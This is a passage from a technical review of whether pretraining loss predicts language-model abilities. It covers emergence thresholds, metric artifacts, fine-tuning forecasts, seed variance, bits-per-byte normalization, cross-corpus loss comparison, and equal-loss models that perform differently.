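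The evidence for the threshold's value is also thin. It comes from the three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four tasks. By the Chinchilla formula, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 2.2 after about 660 billion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 56 billion. With a checkpoint every 43 billion tokens, the largest model would have very few checkpoints above that loss. So most of the evidence that performance is flat above 2.2 probably comes from the other two long runs.

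Du and colleagues attribute the flat stretch in some curves to the difficulty of the tasks. RACE, a reading test, uses much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but scores on it rise from the start. RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional courses. They also see a possible link to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. A language model might have fully learned one pattern, such as addition, while still fitting the rest of its corpus poorly. They don't test either idea.

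They also considered four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had identified as emergent, but left out the one on detecting figures of speech because its test set was too small to give stable scores. On the other three, they report a clear tipping point when they plot performance against loss, so the jumps don't disappear when the axis changes from size to loss. These results don't show how common such jumps are, since the tasks were chosen because earlier work had found jumps in them.

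### Whether the metric creates the threshold

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose a model must get all five tokens of an answer right. If its chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a small test, a model with a 0.2% chance would probably score zero and look unable to do the task. The expected number of wrong tokens, however, falls in equal steps, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

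"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers turned the jump into a smooth improvement. Keeping the original metric but adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models were above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the right option gets the highest probability.

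Du and colleagues' four tasks use both kinds of scoring. To check whether scoring explains the threshold, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gives to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options and averages the total over questions, so lower is better. Both metrics showed a tipping point near the same loss, but the Brier score also improved before it.

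Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any ability to answer the questions. Suppose a model always gives option A a probability of 1. Its Brier score is 0 when A is correct and 2 when another option is correct, because it has an error of 1 on A and 1 on the correct option. A is correct a quarter of the time, so the average is 1.5. A second model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. This is half the first model's score, although neither model uses the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of random guessing, and their models did not score below it until the loss reached the threshold.

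The 0.75 line isn't a perfect test of ability, because the Brier score also penalizes overconfidence. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time beats the 25% expected from chance, but it scores 1.2. The probability of the correct option is better evidence of ability. It averages 0.25 for both of the models that ignore the question and 0.40 for the overconfident one, and in Du and colleagues' experiments it didn't rise until the loss fell below the threshold.

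Schaeffer and colleagues also relied on the Brier score for their evidence on multiple-choice tasks. On BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. Du and colleagues reply that the smooth curves are mostly worse than chance. They suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, which would make the chance score 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beats chance. The division is a guess, but it fits the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues give for questions with two outcomes.

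On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold is probably not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a jump on MMLU with a continuous metric, using other models. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K, however, only by whether the final answer matched exactly, after a chain of reasoning in which one mistake can ruin the result. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits this situation best, so the threshold on the two math tasks may be due much more to the metric.

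Brandfonbrener and colleagues instead measured the loss on the correct answer when it is presented as the completion of a sentence. In 528 models trained on six corpora, this loss fell smoothly as training loss fell, including on MMLU, and they conclude that it shows no emergent behavior. But, as Xia and colleagues observed, right and wrong answers can become more probable together. If the probability of every option rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 to 4.6 nats, but the model is still guessing between the options. Brandfonbrener and colleagues accept that accuracy stays at chance until the loss is low enough, and when they fit accuracy in an appendix, they add a constant to the curve to represent guessing.

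Wei and colleagues had seen the same combination on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the target answers improved in small models but accuracy didn't. They add that they could not use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

If η were a fixed property of a task, every model trained with the same recipe would leave chance at the same loss, however researchers tested it. Snell and colleagues show that this isn't so. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested each one with a few solved examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. To locate the threshold they fitted

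performance = chance + slope × max(η − L, 0),

which is Du and colleagues' formula with a straight line for f.

On both MMLU and GSM8K, the fine-tuned models began to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss than the prompted ones. More fine-tuning data raised the threshold further. The shift was the same for models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, which supports plotting performance against loss even though fine-tuning moved the threshold.

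A model above the prompted threshold can therefore be closer to having the ability than its score suggests. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something the model had already learned or speeds up learning that further pretraining would have produced. The distinction may matter little to anyone testing for dangerous abilities, because in either case a developer who only prompts a model could conclude that it can't do a task that someone could train it to do with a few hundred examples.

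Snell and colleagues also turned the shift into a forecasting method. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were still at or near chance when prompted, on different numbers of examples n, and fitted

η(n) = k × (log n)^a + c.

Setting n to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a prediction of the prompted threshold. When checked against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on all four tasks tested: MMLU, GSM8K, a commonsense quiz and a test of judging grammar.

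An error of 0.1 nats can matter a lot at these losses. By the published Chinchilla constants, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times the compute, even with the best division between parameters and tokens. When Snell and colleagues held back their better checkpoints, they could still predict the threshold with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past it on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about 2 times less on the other two tasks. The 0.1 nats of error they allow in a successful prediction is therefore about as large, in compute, as the longest lead they achieved. Their main predictions were mostly much closer than this rule required.

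### Random seeds and the threshold

A threshold may also depend on chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer models never succeeded. Above a minimum size, models either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between.

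As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump in ability, which might appear at a much larger size with one seed than with another. The runs still fell into two groups, successful and unsuccessful, when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss on the answers, so the split isn't only a product of strict scoring.

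Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero while others scored 25% or more, and with over 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored at or above chance with only 10%.

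The models' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, while their losses on MMLU answers formed separate groups. Models with similar training loss can therefore differ in whether they have an ability when they are near its threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists such splits between seeds among the discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics.

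The Qwen experiment doesn't reproduce Du and colleagues' threshold, however. Models near 0% on a four-option test score below the 25% expected from guessing because they don't answer in the required format. The split is mainly between models that have relearned the format and models that haven't, whereas Du and colleagues' models already scored 25% and had yet to start choosing correctly. Replacing two layers and training on a narrow mixture is also very different from pretraining from scratch. But Du and colleagues trained only one long run at each size, so their results don't show how much the threshold varies between seeds. If it does vary, η is better understood as a range of losses over which success becomes more likely.

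### Forecasting from a known threshold

Once a developer has seen performance on a task rise above chance at a certain loss, they can use that threshold to plan further models with the same recipe. They can fit a scaling law to small runs and solve it for the combinations of parameters and tokens that reach that loss. Du and colleagues suggest using their results this way to estimate the compute needed for a given level of performance. The forecast assumes that the prompt and scoring stay the same, and a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the compute estimate.

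Loss thresholds can't predict when models will improve on tasks where every existing model still scores at chance. Suppose a developer's best model has a loss of 2.1, and two abilities it lacks have thresholds of 2.0 and 1.7. Scores on both tasks are still flat, so the developer can't tell from them which ability will emerge first, only that both thresholds are probably below 2.1. The shared value of 2.2 doesn't help, because other tasks can have much lower thresholds. Du and colleagues warn that there may be no further tipping points at larger scales.

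Fine-tuning can help estimate a threshold that no existing model has reached. Snell and colleagues tried their method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. With prompting alone, even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning, the models did well enough to fit a curve. Snell and colleagues used the curve to estimate that the threshold for prompted models is about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. A model trained on the same data would need roughly 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check this estimate.

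They also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. To make the losses comparable, they measured both on C4, a public collection of web pages. The second version began to score above chance at a higher C4 loss than the first on both MMLU and the commonsense quiz, so a loss threshold may not hold for a model trained on a different corpus, even when loss is measured on the same text.

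## Comparing loss across training data and tokenizers

Snell and colleagues could measure both versions of OpenLLaMA on the same text. But in most comparisons between model families, each developer reports loss on its own training text, split by its own tokenizer, so two published losses can differ even if the models predict language equally well. Simple arithmetic corrects for the different tokenizers. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, and they limit how far different families can be compared on a plot against loss.

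### Bits per byte

Some tokenizers cut text into longer tokens than others, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. Suppose one tokenizer treats "aqueduct" as a single token and a model gives it a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61 nats. Another tokenizer splits the word into "aque" and "duct", and a second model gives the two pieces probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5. The second model predicts the whole word equally well, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, but its average loss is 2.30 nats per token, half that of the first model.

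The solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, also converts nats to bits:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token).

Two models with different tokenizers can rank one way by loss per token and the other way by loss per byte. For example, suppose model A has a loss of 2.20 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes on the test text. Its loss is then 2.20/(0.693 × 4.5), or 0.705 bits per byte. Model B has a loss of 1.80 nats per token, but its tokens average only 3.6 bytes, so its loss is 0.721 bits per byte. B looks much better per token, with a perplexity of 6.0 compared with A's 9.0, but A is slightly better per byte.

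Bits per byte also measures how well a model can be used to compress text. A program can assign short codes to tokens that are likely under the model and long codes to unlikely ones, and the average code length can come very close to the model's loss in bits. Each byte of uncompressed text takes eight bits, so the program could compress a long text to about 8.8% of its original size using model A and about 9.0% using model B. These figures exclude the space needed to store the model itself.

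*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses bits per character, which is almost the same as bits per byte for English. The two differ for other scripts. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a loss of 3 bits per character equals 1 bit per byte.

Even after the conversion, a comparison can be unfair, because a model predicts better when it has more of the preceding text. Huang and colleagues therefore limited all their models to a context of 1,900 tokens. But 1,900 tokens cover about 8,550 bytes for model A and 6,840 for model B, so A would still have 25% more text. Setting the limit in bytes would avoid this.

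### How loss on one corpus relates to loss on another

Even with the same tokenizer, some text is easier to predict than other text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora, with one tokenizer and one architecture. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and each run finished its own learning-rate schedule. The estimated irreducible loss ranged from 0.85 nats per token for source code to 2.17 for general web pages. A loss of 2.0 would therefore be poor on source code, even though it is below the estimated minimum for web pages.

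They found that a simple formula connects the corpora. Take two models with the same number of parameters N and training tokens D, one trained on corpus 0 and the other on corpus 1. Then

L₁(N, D) ≈ K × (L₀(N, D) − E₀)^κ + E₁.

L₀ is the first model's loss on corpus 0, and L₁ is the second model's loss on corpus 1. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses of the two corpora, so L₀ − E₀ is the first model's avoidable loss, the part that more parameters and data could still remove. K scales avoidable loss on corpus 0 to avoidable loss on corpus 1, and κ determines the curvature of the relationship, which is a straight line when κ is 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a shifted power law because it is an ordinary power law once the irreducible losses are subtracted. They estimated E₀ and E₁ from separate scaling laws, which left only K and κ to fit.

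Between these corpora, κ is close to 1, from 0.88 to 1.13, while K varies from 0.55 to 1.72. To test the curves, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus with 10²¹ operations, about 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The curves predicted these models' losses well. The researchers expect that predictions much further out would fail mainly because irreducible loss is hard to estimate.

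A second version of the formula describes one model's losses on two texts. It replaces E₁ with E₁|₀, the loss on text 1 that would remain after unlimited training on corpus 0. E₁|₀ is generally higher than E₁, even when the corpora look alike. For example, unlimited training on SlimPajama, a broad mixture of web pages, books and code, would not bring a model close to the best possible loss on the SmolLM Corpus, another general mixture.

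The fitted constants show how misleading a comparison of training losses can be. The baseline in the table is a model trained to a loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The FineWeb-Edu scaling law predicts that this takes about 115 million parameters and 2.3 billion tokens. The other rows give the fitted curves' predictions for models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from other corpora. The last column is the loss on the correct endings in HellaSwag, the test of choosing what happens next.

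| Training corpus | Main content | Irreducible loss | Training loss | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.17 | 3.18 | 2.99 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 1.97 | 2.97 | 3.05 |
| SlimPajama | Web, books and code | 1.97 | 3.02 | 3.12 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Educational and synthetic text | 1.53 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Mathematics | 1.32 | 1.92 | 3.91 |
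| StarCoder | Source code | 0.85 | 1.48 | 4.03 |

The StarCoder model has by far the lowest training loss but does worst on HellaSwag. It gives each token of the correct ending a little over a third of the probability that the FineWeb-Edu model gives it. The SmolLM model has a much lower training loss than the FineWeb model and nearly the same HellaSwag loss, so ranking the models by HellaSwag loss doesn't simply reverse their ranking by training loss.

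A developer can use the formula to convert these losses to a common scale. After eight small runs on a new corpus, Brandfonbrener and colleagues could translate an existing scaling law to it almost as accurately as if they had trained all 88 models. The share of variation explained fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, while laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained as little as 45%. But the translation needs pairs of models with the same architecture, size and token count on both corpora, and someone comparing Meta's models with Alibaba's has no such pairs. The practical alternative is to measure both families on the same text.

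### Choosing a common text

Comparing models by their loss on the same text favors models trained on similar text. On encyclopedia articles, for example, a model trained largely on encyclopedias will have a lower loss than its general ability would suggest, and a model trained on conversations will have a higher one. These losses correctly measure how well each model predicts encyclopedia articles, but that may be a poor guide to how well it does arithmetic.

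The comparison is even less reliable if a model trained on the test text itself. Models A and B scored 0.705 and 0.721 bits per byte. If 5% of the test text had also appeared in B's training data, and B had memorized those passages well enough to predict them at 0.10 bits per byte, its average would fall to 0.95 × 0.721 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.690. B would then score better than A, although its ability to predict new text would be unchanged. Larger models tend to memorize more, so overlap could also make the larger members of a family look better than they are.

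Most developers don't publish their training data, so an outside researcher usually can't check whether it includes the test text. Huang and colleagues instead used the newest text they could get. They collected 131 million characters of web pages from September and October 2023, 98 million characters of mostly Python code from GitHub, and 101 million characters of mathematics papers. This works only for models whose training data ends before the earliest test text. A model trained in 2026 could have all three collections in its training data. Comparing it fairly with older models means collecting new text and measuring every model again, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

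"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" compared compression, measured in bits per character, with benchmark scores for 31 public models, of which 19 were general-purpose, nine specialized in code and three in mathematics. It paired web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, GitHub code with programming tests, and research papers with mathematical problems. In each area, the average score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a Pearson correlation of about −0.95. Most individual tests showed the same pattern.

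Huang and colleagues' result is the best evidence that loss can rank models from different developers. The models had different tokenizers, training data and sizes, and some had different architectures, yet their loss on new text predicted most of the variation in their scores. Huang and colleagues call the relationship a "universal principle", but their evidence doesn't show that it is universal. A correlation of −0.95 leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. If the models' average scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the predictions would typically miss by nearly 5 points. An error of that size hardly matters when ranking a weak model against a strong one, but it could be as large as the difference in scores between two models with similar loss.

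The choice of models also favors the result. The study left out poorly trained models because their scores are noisy, so it doesn't cover the range where loss falls while scores stay at chance. It included specialized models only in their own area. Testing code models on web text and general knowledge would have been a harder test, and the StarCoder row suggests that they would do badly on both. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the linear relationship holds for code, on the grounds that code has strict syntax and formally defined structures that ordinary language lacks. Huang and colleagues did measure code separately, though mostly in one programming language.

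Benchmark scores can be contaminated too. A model trained on the test questions scores higher than its loss on new text would predict. To detect this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model assigned the lowest probability. If even these had a fairly high probability, the model had probably been trained on the question. This check matters for any plot of scores against loss, because a model far above the trend may be unusually capable or may have been trained on the answers.

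### Whether training data still matters on a common text

*LLMs on the Line* changes one thing at a time, whereas the public models that Huang and colleagues compared differ in many ways at once. The researchers collected over 6,000 checkpoints, some from models they trained from scratch and others from public models. They measured each checkpoint's loss on several common texts and on the correct answers to ten multiple-choice tests. Then they fitted Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula to each setup, usually using 200 to 800 checkpoints, and compared the curves.

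Changing the training corpus moved models to a different curve relating loss on a common text to task loss. The main plots use FineWeb-Edu as the common text for every model, including those trained on C4 or the Pile, and models with the same FineWeb-Edu loss had clearly different task losses. The same thing happened when the researchers used C4 as the common text. In one exception, models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it fell on the same curve, probably because removing duplicates hardly changes what kind of text the corpus contains.

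None of the other changes had nearly as large an effect. The revised version of the paper reports the area between the baseline curve and the curve after each change, with losses in bits per byte.

| What changed | Area from baseline curve |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

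The areas cover losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte, and no real model can reach the lowest part of that range. They are therefore more useful for ranking the causes than for estimating the gap between two actual models. The 0.02 for size may not be an effect of size, because the curves for size and optimizer settings differ from each other by 0.00, and their shared distance from the baseline could come from how the baseline was fitted.

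The small effect of architecture is more surprising, because one of the two main designs was Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with earlier ones as a transformer does. Other experiments have found differences between architectures at equal loss.

The first version of the paper named training data and the tokenizer together as the factors that determine the curve, and called the tokenizer's effect "moderate". The revised version calls it minor. The first version describes no correction for token length, and it builds on Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who average loss per token. The revised version measures loss in bits per byte, which could explain the change.

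To see how, suppose that all models lie on one line in bits per byte:

task loss = 2 × web loss − 0.4.

One tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token on both the web text and the task text, and the other averages 4.0. Converting from bits per byte to nats per token multiplies both losses by 3.12 for the first tokenizer and by 2.77 for the second. The slope stays at 2, but the constant becomes −1.25 for the first and −1.11 for the second. At a web loss of 2.20 nats per token, the first tokenizer's models have a task loss of 3.15 and the second's have 3.29. The two sets of models therefore fall on separate lines when plotted in nats per token, but on the same line in bits per byte.

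In the first version, two nearly identical tokenizers also gave different curves when only one added markers at the beginning and end of the text. The choice of units could explain some of this difference too. A marker that is easy to predict adds almost nothing to the total loss but counts as a token, so it lowers the average loss per token and barely affects bits per byte. But markers can also change what a model predicts after them, and converting units does not remove that effect. Byte normalization therefore probably explains most of the change between versions, and plotting the same checkpoints in both units would show whether it does.

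These curves describe the loss on correct answers, and the formula can fit this loss well even when a model can't do the task. Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on two of the ten tests, yet their answer losses followed the curve just as closely. The finding that size and architecture hardly matter is therefore about answer loss. It extends to accuracy only if models with the same answer loss also choose the right option equally often.

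Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted the error rate on multiple-choice tests against training loss and got a different curve for each corpus. When they plotted it against the loss on the correct answers instead, the models from all six corpora fell roughly on one trend, except perhaps at high losses on some tests. They suggest that training data affects accuracy mainly by changing the loss on the answers. If that's right, the gaps in loss between corpora in *LLMs on the Line* would show up in accuracy as well, at least for models good enough to beat chance.

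The experiments are also small. The models trained from scratch had at most 420 million parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter. The public models go up to 20 billion parameters, but some had too few checkpoints to fit a curve. Training data clearly matters at this scale, but it is unknown how large the gaps are between today's largest models, which developers train on far more varied text.

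The two studies' results may be compatible because they compared different sets of models and corpora. Huang and colleagues' models ranged from weak to strong, and nearly all their developers trained on large, broad collections of web text. A gap of a few points between corpora would look like scatter around the line. *LLMs on the Line* compares corpora with different content in order to find that gap.

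### The perplexity-capability correspondence

Lourie and colleagues generalize the result of *LLMs on the Line* into a rule they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence". If two models trained on the same data have the same perplexity, they have the same capabilities, whatever their size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. In an appendix, they explain that the data determines a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a model's position on that curve, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to reach it.

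The name is slightly misleading because perplexity per token can't be compared between tokenizers, as the example of models A and B shows. Lourie and colleagues use bits per character in their experiments, which avoids the problem.

*LLMs on the Line* measured losses on the answers to multiple-choice tests and found that the fitted curves nearly coincide. The rule is also broader than this finding, because "the same capabilities" would include accuracy, writing, long calculations and anything else a model can do.

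In the same appendix, Lourie and colleagues add their own evidence by plotting accuracy against loss for models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. The models were trained for different lengths of time, and some had randomly chosen depth and width. On each task, the models fell along a single curve, though the curve was not always smooth or even steadily rising. This extends the result to accuracy, but all the models were trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, and the six tasks were again multiple-choice.

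The overlap is limited evidence because the models are so small. On MMLU, one of the six tasks, they are probably all guessing, since even Du and colleagues' 28 larger models stayed near chance. If so, their MMLU scores would be similar whether or not equal loss means equal ability. The easier tasks, such as school science questions, are better evidence.

In the text accompanying the plots, Lourie and colleagues also make a weaker claim than the rule, that models with the same loss have a similar distribution of capabilities. This allows for differences between individual models. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that loss "fully captures capability" when the data is fixed, but their results support the weaker claim.

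The rule is a reasonable working assumption for their purpose, which is to choose between two model designs by training small versions on the same text. They recommend checking it each time by plotting results on a few easy tasks. When they compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, the results for both designs fell on a common trend.

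They also state that changing the data breaks the correspondence. The rule therefore can't justify comparing model families from different developers at equal loss, because their training data almost always differs.

### Using a loss axis for different model families

Developers' published losses aren't enough to compare several model families by loss. A researcher has to run each model on the same recent text, with the same amount of context, and express the results in bits per byte. This requires the probabilities that the base model, the version before post-training, assigns to each token. Huang and colleagues also used only base models. Many companies release only the post-trained version or don't give access to the probabilities, so their models can't be included in the comparison.

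Comparing loss on one text isn't enough, because the choice of text can determine which models count as equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models from different families both have a loss of 0.70 bits per byte on web pages, but on scientific papers the first has 0.80 and the second 0.74. If the second model does better on a physics exam, the web loss suggests that models of equal ability differ on physics, while the loss on papers suggests that the second model is stronger in this field. Averaging the two losses doesn't avoid the choice, because the result depends on how much weight each text gets. It is more informative to repeat the comparison on each text and check whether the conclusion changes.

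For a single task, a model's loss on the correct answers is a better basis for comparison than its training loss. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, loss on the correct answers had roughly the same relationship to accuracy across all six training corpora, and training loss did not. But it measures ability at that task rather than general ability, so it can't show whether some other behavior changes as models become more capable overall. It also requires a set of correct answers, which many behaviors don't have.

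For a general axis, the regression used to test sufficiency can include the family:

performance = f(L) + c × log₁₀ N + d + error,

where L is now the loss on the common text and d is a separate constant for each family. If the values of d differ by more than their margins of error, models from different families don't perform equally at equal loss, and part of the difference comes from the family. This includes its training data but also everything else its developer did differently. A constant may still be too simple, because curves from different corpora can have different slopes. With enough models in each family, the researcher can fit a separate curve for each and compare them only over the losses they share.

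The regression needs several models or checkpoints per family. If a study includes one model from each of ten developers, every model has its own d, and the equation can fit any result. A model that lies above the trend might have been trained on more suitable text or on the test questions, or it might really behave differently from other models of its ability. The plot alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Comparisons within a family trained on one corpus are stronger evidence than comparisons between families, because model size and training length can vary while the data stays the same.

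## Models with equal loss that perform differently

Comparing models trained on the same corpus removes the largest known source of performance differences at equal loss. Such models can still differ in size, optimizer settings, length of training or architecture, and researchers have found cases where each of these seems to affect performance even when loss is equal. In most of these cases, the difference appears only after further training on a new task.

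### Larger models near the minimum loss

The cleanest evidence that models with equal loss can perform differently comes from artificial text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated training data from three sources whose true probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each), and Meta's OPT, limited to 2,000 common tokens. They therefore knew the lowest possible loss for each source, such as 3.196 nats for the grammar, and trained models until the loss had almost reached it. These models filled in a hidden token from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next one.

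Liu and colleagues mainly used linear probes to test what the models had learned. They froze a model and trained a simple classifier on its representations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. For the grammar data, the classifier had to identify the grammatical category of part of a sentence. At almost the same pretraining loss, larger models were more accurate by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT text. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

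Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer with an extra objective designed to harm its performance on other tasks without changing its loss. They also tested a hypothetical model, which they call a lookup table, that represents a sentence only as the list of correct probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
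| Deliberately harmed transformer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose the correct probability of some token is either 0.2 or 0.8 at each of two positions, and the category depends on whether the two probabilities match. A linear classifier that sees only the two probabilities can get at most three of the four combinations right, because no straight line separates the matches from the mismatches. A model that computes whether they match while making its predictions may hold the answer as a single number, which the classifier can use directly. Loss measures only the final probabilities, so it can't distinguish between these models.

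### Flat and sharp solutions

Liu and colleagues explain their results by the flatness of the solution that training finds. Many settings of the weights can give the same minimum loss. If someone adds a little random noise with variance σ² to every weight at such a minimum, the loss rises by about

½ × σ² × Tr(H).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature along each weight, so a flat solution has a small trace. On a third grammar task, the ordinary transformer and the deliberately harmed one both had a loss of 3.20. The ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the harmed model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Adding the same small amount of noise to the weights would raise the harmed model's loss 2.4 times as much as the ordinary model's.

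Ordinary training tends to find flat solutions because it estimates each change to the weights from a small batch of text. Text is partly unpredictable, so the estimates stay noisy and the weights keep moving even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, this noise moves the weights along the set of minimum-loss solutions toward flatter ones. That would explain why extra training helps after the loss has converged.

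The argument also applies to model size. A large network can reproduce a smaller one by copying its weights or setting the extra ones to zero, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's. Among grammar models with more than 9 million parameters, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

The link from flatness to better transfer is the weakest part of the argument. Liu and colleagues prove it only for a one-layer transformer that restores a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One solution counts brackets with two neurons, while another memorizes the answers with many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. The counting solution is flatter, and it transfers to measuring the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets. For the other datasets, the evidence is a correlation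 between flatness and accuracy. The proof about training covers plain stochastic gradient descent, but the actual models used AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer.

These experiments refute the sufficiency claim as a general statement about neural networks. They can still be compatible with Du and colleagues' narrower claim about prompted models trained on ordinary text. The ordinary transformer in the table was 0.008 nats above the minimum loss, while Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.15 to 0.25 nats above the irreducible loss, depending on the constants used. Liu and colleagues accept that reaching the minimum on real text takes too much compute for now. Until a model reaches it, further training normally lowers the loss, so training doesn't continue at constant loss as it did in these experiments.

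The difference in how the models were tested is a less complete defense. Du and colleagues prompted their models, while Liu and colleagues trained a classifier or fine-tuned the whole network. But Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Xie and others in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt, despite similar perplexity. So the advantage of size at equal loss isn't limited to models that were trained further.

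### Weight decay

A more practical counterexample involves weight decay, in which most optimizers shrink every weight slightly at each training step. The fraction removed is the learning rate times a setting λ, which developers usually leave at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that received no other adjustments would halve in about 17,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and in about 1,700 at λ = 1.

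*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares models trained with different weight decay settings. Plasticity is how well a model learns a new task in further training. The models were versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens over about 100,000 steps. The researchers evaluated them on five language and common-sense tests, then fine-tuned them on six collections of worked reasoning problems.

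| Weight decay λ | Pretraining loss | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank on reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Third |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | First |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Second |

The model with λ = 0.3 has a loss only 0.012 nats higher than the default model. This is less than the 0.02 nats of random variation between seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, so the two are close to an equal-loss pair. The model with λ = 1 is nearly 0.1 nats worse than the default. It was five percentage points behind before fine-tuning, but ahead on the reasoning problems afterwards.

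The reversal was probably caused by the fine-tuning rather than by the use of different tests before and after it. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the five language tests themselves, and report that values of λ above 0.1 helped there too.

Part of the explanation may be that, as with the lookup table, how well a model predicts doesn't determine how easily information can be extracted from it. Linear probes on models with higher weight decay were better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones and at sorting news articles by topic, though the models' predictions were no better. Higher weight decay also gave simpler attention matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The researchers call all three explanations correlational because they couldn't change one of these properties while holding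 the others fixed.

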